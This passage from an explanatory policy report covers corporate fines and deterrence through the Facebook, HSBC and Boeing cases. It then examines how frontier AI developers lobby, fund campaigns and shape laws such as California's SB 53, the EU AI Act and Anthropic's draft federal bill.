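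| | Value of the fine at the time of the breach | Average cost at a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine that would deter | $3 billion | $300 million |
| Legal maximum | $600 million | $60 million |
| Settlement | $400 million | $40 million |
| Settlement paid five years later | $272 million | $27 million |

The manufacturer now expects to lose $27 million for a gain of $300 million. Delay helps it even more if it can keep breaking the rule while the case continues.

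An organisation caught breaking a rule may lose customers and face lawsuits from victims, as well as fines. Boeing lost far more when governments grounded the 737 MAX than it has paid in criminal fines. But these other costs are smallest where a rule is needed most, such as when a factory's pollution harms people who are not its customers.

The people who choose to break a rule often don't pay the fine. A company's shareholders bear that loss, while a manager who approved a false certificate may have collected a $2 million bonus and left. If she had a one-in-ten chance of being punished, a personal fine would have to be $20 million to deter her, and she probably couldn't pay it. The threat of prison could deter her at the same odds, because the company cannot serve her sentence. But prosecutors would have to prove what she knew, and in a large organisation several people may each know only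 part of what happened.

### What size can buy

Large firms can also reduce their chance of punishment. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was almost 200 times the budget of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, according to Common Dreams (2019). A big company may also rationally spend more on a case than the case is worth. If it expects 20 similar cases at $1 million each, it can justify spending $10 million to win the first, provided the victory ends the other 19. More generally, wealthy groups that deal with the government repeatedly can accept short-term losses for long-term gains (Wansley, 2019).

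Some firms can threaten to leave. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft, which had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it, stopped operating in the city two days later. They returned the following year, after the state legislature overrode the rule. Austin was a small part of their business, so leaving cost them little. A company that sells to most of a large country has more to lose by leaving, and if it only moves its headquarters abroad, it must still follow that country's rules on what it sells there.

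It is often hard to tell whether a company's threat to relocate worked. In April 2015 the British bank HSBC announced that it was considering moving its headquarters out of London. That July the government said it would gradually cut its levy on banks' balance sheets, and HSBC eventually stayed. But the government also introduced a new tax on bank profits at the same time, and it may have had other reasons for both changes.

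Officials may avoid imposing a heavy penalty even when the firm makes no threats, because they know it could close a factory in a town with few other employers, or a company that runs a hospital. The government may also need the firm's products. Boeing is a major military contractor and one of the largest American exporters, according to The American Bazaar.

### Inspecting before the harm

In Becker's simple condition, the chance of punishment is fixed, but a manufacturer facing a $3 billion fine has a reason to spend up to $3 billion avoiding it. Glaeser and Shleifer argued in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003) that this incentive helps explain why regulation grew in the United States in the early twentieth century. Until then, Americans had controlled businesses mainly by suing them after accidents. As firms grew, they became better able to subvert the courts through expensive lawyers,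 political pressure or bribes.

Suppose a safety device costs a railroad $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The device prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year, so a railroad that always had to pay for its accidents would install it. But if the railroad can defeat any lawsuit for $200 million, an accident costs it only that much. The device then saves the railroad only $2 million a year, so the railroad will not buy it.

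If an inspector checks for the device every year and the fine for not having it is $6 million, the railroad will install it, because nobody spends $200 million to avoid a $6 million fine. Inspection before an accident replaces a rare, enormous penalty with a smaller, more regular one that is less worth fighting. In their 2001 working paper, Glaeser and Shleifer add that the courts are especially vulnerable where wealth and political power are very unequal.

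Their theory is an alternative to Stigler's view that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that regulators are also open to bias and subversion, so neither courts nor regulators are always better. The objection is serious because the railroad would not pay $200 million to avoid the fine, but it might willingly give an inspector a $100,000 favour. In Gujarat, the factories' own auditors seem to have given false readings for even less.

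### Facebook and the $5 billion fine

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about who could see their data. It agreed not to mislead them again, to run a privacy programme, and to pay an outside firm to assess the programme every two years. In March 2018 journalists reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used a personality quiz to collect the data of millions of users. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order in several ways. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC chairman, quoting the judge who approved the settlement, called this the second-largest monetary penalty the United States had obtained "in any context".

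When news of the FTC's $5 billion fine leaked, Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2 percent, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, according to MIT Technology Review. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion for the fine, as the Open Markets Institute notes, so investors were expecting a large penalty. If they had also seen an even chance that the FTC would impose limits on data collection costing Facebook $20 billion, news that there would be no such limits would have added $10 billion to its value, even if the fine hurt as much as they had expected. The rise is therefore better evidence that investors had feared restrictions on the business than that they thought $5 billion was trivial, though critics took it as proof that the fine was too small.

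The FTC's commissioners approved the $5 billion settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) defended it for the majority in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*. They pointed out that the penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23 percent of its profit, and argued that no court was likely to award anything close to it. The largest civil penalty a court had ever imposed in an FTC consumer protection case was $168 million, against the television company Dish Network, although the theoretical maximum in that case was more than $727 billion.

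Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that the majority had cited no analysis of how much Facebook had gained. In 2012, by contrast, Google had paid the FTC more than five times its unjust gains, which by Becker's condition would deter a company with a one-in-five chance of punishment. Without a figure for Facebook's gain, nobody can make the same calculation for its $5 billion fine. If Facebook had a 50 percent chance of punishment, the fine would deter violations that gained it up to $2.5 billion, which is less than 5 percent of a year's revenue.

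The settlement also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom its founder Mark Zuckerberg could not remove with his own votes. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was following its privacy programme, and faced civil and criminal penalties for certifying falsely. Simons and colleagues doubted that a court would have ordered changes to the board, because the FTC could not show that the existing board was illegal.

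Chopra thought most of this was paperwork. The order required Facebook to document privacy risks but mostly let the company decide which risks to accept. The earlier violations had happened while PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor under the 2012 order, was checking the privacy programme.

Chopra's strongest objection was to how the settlement treated Facebook's officers and directors, whom it released from liability for past violations of the 2012 order. FTC orders already oblige a company's officers and directors to take all reasonable steps to comply, so they cannot escape liability by not asking questions. The majority did not cite any sworn testimony from Zuckerberg. It is hard to see why he would fear the new certificates much if the FTC was willing to give up claims under the old order without questioning him under oath. The majority replied that such releases are normal bargaining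 chips. MIT Technology Review reported that another dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued for taking Facebook to court.

### HSBC and the bank that was too important to convict

Unlike Facebook, whose case was civil, HSBC risked a criminal conviction in December 2012. The bank admitted that its poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business, and that it had handled payments that broke American sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion, roughly 9 percent of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an independent monitor.

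The US Justice Department gave HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company behaves for a set period, in this case five years. Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, said that if HSBC had been prosecuted, it would almost certainly have lost its American banking licence and the banking system would have been destabilised. In 2016 Republican staff of a House committee reported that senior officials had overruled the department's own money-laundering prosecutors, who wanted to bring charges, and that British officials had warned about the effect on financial markets. The staff were political opponents of the administration, but they relied on the Treasury's internal records.

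Breuer may have been right about the danger. If so, HSBC's size protected it from a penalty that a small bank would have faced for the same conduct, and this would not have required corruption by the bank or the prosecutors. Prosecutors could have charged individual bankers without endangering the licence, but they charged none.

### Boeing's two agreements

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about the flight software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. At the same time, the department signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the company. Fortune (2025) put the settlement at $2.5 billion, but the fine was only $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, which might have won much of it anyway.

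On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer recounts on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Justice Department decided that May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. One of his reasons was that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

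Prosecutors could still have taken Boeing to trial, but they agreed to drop the charge under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). The agreement set the total fine at $487.2 million, which prosecutors described as the legal maximum, but gave Boeing credit for the $243.6 million it had already paid. Boeing also put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families. It promised to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, although anything it had spent since July 2024 counted towards that total. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant, and there would be no independent monitor.

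In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge O'Connor called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession in 2021. He agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, because the law lets a judge refuse prosecutors' request to drop a case only in extreme circumstances, such as bad faith, and not simply because the judge disagrees with them.

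The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In March 2026, the court found that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted, but held that it had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May, it refused to rehear the appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

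The "maximum" fine of $487.2 million depended on what prosecutors counted. It was based on twice the gain, which implies that Boeing had gained $243.6 million, but the law also allows twice the victims' loss. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to one passenger's family, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. If the loss for each of the 346 victims were that large, the limit would be about $20 billion. A court would probably allow less, since jury awards can include grief and the statute covers only financial loss, but the limit could still be well above $487.2 million.

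Even a fine of twice the gain would have deterred Boeing only if the company had expected at least a 50% chance of being punished. Its employees had little reason to expect that when they misled the regulator, because the deception might never have been discovered if the aircraft had not crashed.

No court has held an individual responsible either. A jury acquitted a Boeing technical pilot who argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failings, and the government later dropped its case against the company. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety problems behind the Alaska Airlines accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

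### The case for settling

Prosecutors who hesitate to seek a conviction against a large company usually have Arthur Andersen in mind. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen collapsed, although most of its about 28,000 employees in the United States had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

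Andersen may be an unusual case, because an accounting firm has little to sell except its reputation. In 2013 the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. Prosecutors may have convicted only companies they expected to survive, so his finding does not prove that HSBC would have been safe. But it suggests that prosecutors should have to show why a particular company would collapse.

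A fine can also be too large for a company to pay. If a battery manufacturer is worth $1 billion, a $3 billion fine will bankrupt it before it has paid in full. Workers may lose their jobs and customers their warranties, while the managers who broke the rule may already have left. Since the company can't pay more than it has, raising the fine above $1 billion adds nothing to deterrence.

Settlements can also produce changes that a court would not order, and produce them sooner, as with Facebook's privacy committee. But a company can break its promises, and the government then has to decide again whether it is willing to prosecute. Boeing promised a better compliance programme in 2021. The government found that Boeing had not delivered one, and its final response was another agreement, with weaker outside supervision than the plea deal that O'Connor had rejected.

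### How often companies offend again

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had also violated the new order that came with Facebook's $5 billion fine. Meta denied this.

A few companies that settled many times could account for most of Monaco's figure, so it does not show that 10 to 20 percent of companies that settle offend again. Large companies will also appear more often because they have more employees who might break the law. And a later settlement may cover conduct that came before an earlier one. HSBC signed further deferred prosecution agreements in 2018 over currency trading and in 2019 over tax evasion by clients of its Swiss private bank, but in both cases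 the conduct dated from before the 2012 agreement.

The government can count only the offences it discovers. If it discovers one in ten, nine out of ten companies that commit one more offence after a settlement will appear to have reformed. To find out whether settlements deter less than convictions, researchers would need to compare companies that settled with similar ones that went to trial, but very few large companies go to trial.

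## How AI developers influence the rules written for them

Most of the railroads, banks and aircraft makers in earlier cases faced rules that had been in force for years, but governments are still writing the rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers can therefore gain more by influencing a draft than by evading a finished rule. Critics accuse them of seeking strict rules, especially licences, to keep out smaller rivals, and also of seeking weak rules or none.

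### The charge that developers want licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. This looked like one of Stigler's examples of a leading firm asking the state to decide who may compete with it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of this the following month, comparing them to the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's story.

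The accusation is most plausible when compliance costs about the same for every firm. Suppose a licence requires tests and paperwork that cost $20 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 percent. The large developer might profit from the rule, even if it found it a nuisance, because the rule would burden smaller competitors more.

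*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends this argument to almost any law written for a single technology. Following Olson, Dickinson expects large technology companies to dominate the drafting because they have far more at stake than any member of the public. Legislators also have to guess how the technology will develop. Dickinson would leave AI mostly to general laws on fraud, contracts and negligence, which are harder for one industry to shape because they apply to everyone. This would avoid a licensing barrier, but people can usually sue only after they are harmed. Glaeser and Shleifer's doubts about lawsuits against very large companies also apply.

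Defenders of AI laws reply that legislators can exempt small firms. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a rule can also favour one large company over another. Early drafts of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI could have done this easily because it ran its best models on servers it controlled. Meta let people download its models and could not switch off their copies. Legislators later limited the requirement to models still under the developer's control.

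Developers may also ask for rules because they believe the risks are real. Altman called for regulation of superhuman AI in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, so he can't have invented the danger to protect its market share. But an executive who sincerely fears AI may still be biased about the remedy, and may find it easy to believe that the safest policy is one that lets careful, well-funded companies like his keep developing it. A company's response to a particular rule that would cost it money is better evidence of its motives than its executives' statements about rules in general.

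### The charge that they want weak rules

OpenAI's record on particular rules supports the opposite charge, that it tries to avoid regulation. In June 2023 TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.

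A company can have good reasons to oppose a rule. It may know that a proposed test measures the wrong thing, or that a requirement will be obsolete before it takes effect. OpenAI could argue that Altman wanted licences for much more capable models, while the European draft would have burdened models that posed little danger. If so, the company should have accepted stricter rules as its models improved.

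Both charges can be true, because companies differ and one company can want different things from different rules. A developer might also prefer a modest national law that satisfies the public and prevents anything stricter. Richard Olney recommended much the same strategy to the railroads in 1892.

People who make accusations of regulatory capture often have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to comply with new rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of influence on American AI policy, questions the sincerity of companies and investors whose complaints about capture serve their own interests. It also points out that most people in AI policy use "regulatory capture" only for strict rules that protect established firms, which leaves out successful lobbying for weak rules.

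### What researchers have counted

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. The table shows the means of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Means of influence | What companies do | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others, and supply the standards and measurements that officials adopt | 15 |
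| Advocacy | Lobby legislators directly or through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Direct research agendas or promote particular researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose which facts to release and when | 9 |

The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. This lends some support to the second charge. But none of the groups interviewed represented the industry, and the counts are of how many experts raised a subject, not how often companies use a method or whether it works. Wei and colleagues also define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss, who require proof that the industry intended the result.

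The study is most useful for showing where to look for industry influence. Lobbying is the easiest of the four to measure, and Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85 percent of them. Agenda-setting is much harder to measure because a company that succeeds at it may never need to lobby against a rule.

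In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The articles came from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The two most common categories were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

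This count cannot show how common capture is. Journalists write more about lobbying when ministers are meeting to discuss regulation, so 100 articles from quieter months might contain far fewer instances. Successful secret lobbying would not appear. The count also cannot show whether any of the reported behaviour changed a rule, or whether the change was for the worse, since a lobbyist who says that a rule will stifle innovation may be correct.

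*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others had sent to American federal agencies about 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI. If companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence, as Wagner's theory of information capture suggests, their comments might be expected to cite more sources than other commenters' did.

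Businesses included fewer citations in their public comments than any other group except private individuals. Among comments of equal length, those from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also note that companies calling for "evidence-based" policy were supplying less evidence.

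The result is a weaker objection to Wagner than it seems. Her complaint was about the total amount of material, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in amount. Tran and colleagues also left out reports and articles attached to the comments, which could have contained much of the material. A developer's main advantage is what it knows about its own models, and it can describe that without citing anyone.

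Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that companies did. The associations usually represent the same companies, so the companies may be leaving the formal arguments to them.

Fewer citations do not mean less influence either. The earlier study by Yackee and Yackee found that only business comments changed final rules. Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to officials, not what the officials did with it. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

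### From government to AI companies and back

Birhane and colleagues also describe a revolving door between governments and AI companies. Michael Kratsios was US chief technology officer during Donald Trump's first term, then became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. He returned in 2025 to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

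In Britain, Rishi Sunak set up a similar institute as prime minister and later became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. British rules barred him from lobbying the government for them until two years after he left office.

Cédric O's case comes closer to the usual allegation. He was France's digital minister until 2022 and then became an adviser to the French developer Mistral. In late 2023, both Mistral and the French government opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. But France had its own reason to protect a promising national company, and might have taken the same position even if O had never worked for Mistral. The final act still included binding rules for these models.

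Nobody seems to have studied officials who deal with AI as closely as Tabakovic and Wollmann studied patent examiners, so it is unclear whether any of these moves affected a decision. Some moves may have helped the public. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and few people who had never worked at a developer would have known as much about testing frontier models.

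### What $79 million bought in the midterms

Federal election records provide better figures. In the 2026 midterms, much of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The money came mainly from two opposing networks. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that one of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws.

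Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money was not spent on elections.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June 2026 he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

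Stan's figures for the Bores race add up to about $23 million, while Sledge puts the two networks' spending at $21.3 million. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, includes other AI groups and the cryptocurrency industry, and her figures for the most expensive races imply a total of about $27 million. The totals differ partly because the writers counted different groups, and the dates of their records may also play a part.

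National totals differ much more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given by late September to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Other totals include only super PAC spending.

| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs on federal elections | White |
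| Over $180 million | Donations from the AI industry, whether or not the groups had spent them | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | White |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main AI networks in primaries | Sledge |

The best estimate of what AI groups spent on congressional candidates is $79 million, because about $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups. Part of the gap between donations and spending is money the groups kept. Leading the Future, for instance, finished with just over $20 million. AI groups also spent money on state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), and federal totals leave that out.

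The general election went badly for Leading the Future. It spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was South Carolina's Senate election, which Darline Graham, a Republican, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that it spent $4.8 million on Graham, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

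Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. In Alabama it spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in a primary, who lost the general election. In the closest races, most of the Republicans that either side supported lost, according to a tally by Fortune that Stan cites. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of these candidates would probably have lost even if no AI money had been spent. Voters were also angry about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

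The money may still have had influence despite these defeats. White suggests that groups give to sure winners to buy or reward their loyalty. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may also decide not to write an AI bill, which wouldn't show up in election results. But Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. If the money frightened legislators, they will probably propose fewer or weaker AI bills in the next Congress, especially if they face competitive primaries.

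### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Developers influenced a major AI bill in California before the networks existed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers guard against catastrophic harm from their largest models. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed new regulator from the bill and limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred.

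Legislators adopted much of that change in August. They dropped the plan for a new regulator, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and mostly restricted the attorney general to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. Industry lobbying may have influenced him, but prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of what Newsom would have done without the lobbying, and nobody has published any.

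Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with Anthropic's support. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. One draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

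*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Amodei later described Anthropic's strategy in a post on X, translated in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He said that the company had sought the strictest rules that could realistically pass, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised it for this. The veto of SB 1047 partly supports him, since a stricter bill failed and a weaker one passed. But what can realistically pass depends partly on companies' opposition, so a developer that treats the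 political limits as fixed may be accepting limits that its competitors created.

### Europe's code of practice and the "omnibus"

When the European Union passed the AI Act, it left much of the detail for later. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can do so. Independent experts wrote the code between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

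Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the model developers had their own workshops with the experts while civil society groups had far less access. Some later changes suited developers. For example, the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider.

The workshops alone do not prove capture, because the experts could hardly write practical rules for testing frontier models without talking to the people who test them. The developers also did not get everything they wanted. The final code still required outside evaluators, with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign it.

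The industry had more success with the timetable for other parts of the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. Birhane and colleagues note that in October the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation. In November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months.

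The Commission explained, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the rules were not ready. Enforcing a rule before anyone knows how to meet it makes little sense. But industry experts do much of the work on such standards, so a slow process can delay a law even if nobody lobbies against it. To decide whether this happened, researchers would need to know who held up the standards and why. The omnibus mostly kept the duties on general-purpose models that the code covers.

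### Whether national rules should override state laws

American developers can also seek a national law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. The national law can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose California requires an outside audit every year and Congress requires one every three years. If the federal law is a floor, developers in California still need an annual audit, but if it is a ceiling, they need one only every three years.

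There are good arguments for a single national rule. A developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty different reporting forms would cost money without making anyone safer. That cost would be hardest on small companies, so differing state laws could protect large ones from competition. But when a rule bars lower levels of government from setting stricter ones, an industry has to win only once. The national banks won this way, as did Uber and Lyft in Texas.

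The content of any federal law therefore matters. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years without putting comparable federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future campaigns for a national rulebook that would override state laws, while Amodei says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

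### The bill Anthropic sent to Congress

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress and that seemed to conflict with that position. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

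Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker. He argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry".

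The word "imminent" is the most serious problem. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 1 in 50 chance of helping somebody kill 10,000 people with a biological weapon over the next two years. The expected number of deaths is 200, but a court might well decide that the risk is not imminent, because the attacker would still have to obtain materials and build the weapon. By the time the attack was imminent, blocking the model would probably not prevent it.

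The rule on payment is also weaker than it looks. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to give factories clean results even without a contract tying their fee to one, because they knew the factories would decide whether to hire them again. If AI developers can choose their evaluators, those evaluators could face the same pressure.

One advantage of a high bar is that it limits how officials can use the power to block a model. Under a vaguer law, a government could hold up a model because it disliked the company or wanted to help a competitor. This is Schauer's argument for precise rules, and it applies even if Anthropic also benefits from the high bar. But the argument doesn't show that the bar has to include imminence, since a law could instead specify how likely and how severe a harm must be.

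Anthropic's first response came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language because policymakers had asked to see them in that form. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and the draft did not include everything the company wanted. The company also said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

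Mowshowitz accepts that a company may circulate a draft law weaker than its ideal, but objects that an opening draft affects where negotiations start. If safety-minded legislators believe that the developer most in favour of regulation wants only what is in the draft, they may think it hopeless to ask for more. Politicians who want weaker rules can then treat Anthropic's draft as the strictest position in the debate.

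In December, according to 凤凰网, Amodei also conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its preemption provisions were too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation. He said it would support internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, and evaluators with access similar to that of employees. It also wanted waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI, and rules under which serious safety concerns could delay or block a release.

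Several of these measures would cost Anthropic money or delay its work, so supporting them in Congress would be better evidence of its motives than the post. Support for waiting periods is the hardest to interpret, because they would slow Anthropic down but, if they applied to every developer, could also stop a competitor from overtaking it. Anthropic's position on the details would be clearer evidence, especially if it supported a waiting period that began when its own model was behind.

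## How AI developers comply with the rules already in force

While Congress considers new bills, frontier developers already have to comply with two major laws that cover their models, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
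| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same large developers | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents | Much the same | Document every model; for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
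| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York will give developers 72 hours to report. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

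Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined anyone under these rules. The Commission has had its powers for only four months. California has had its powers for almost a year, and in that time OpenAI has faced at least two public complaints.

### A duty to keep your own promises

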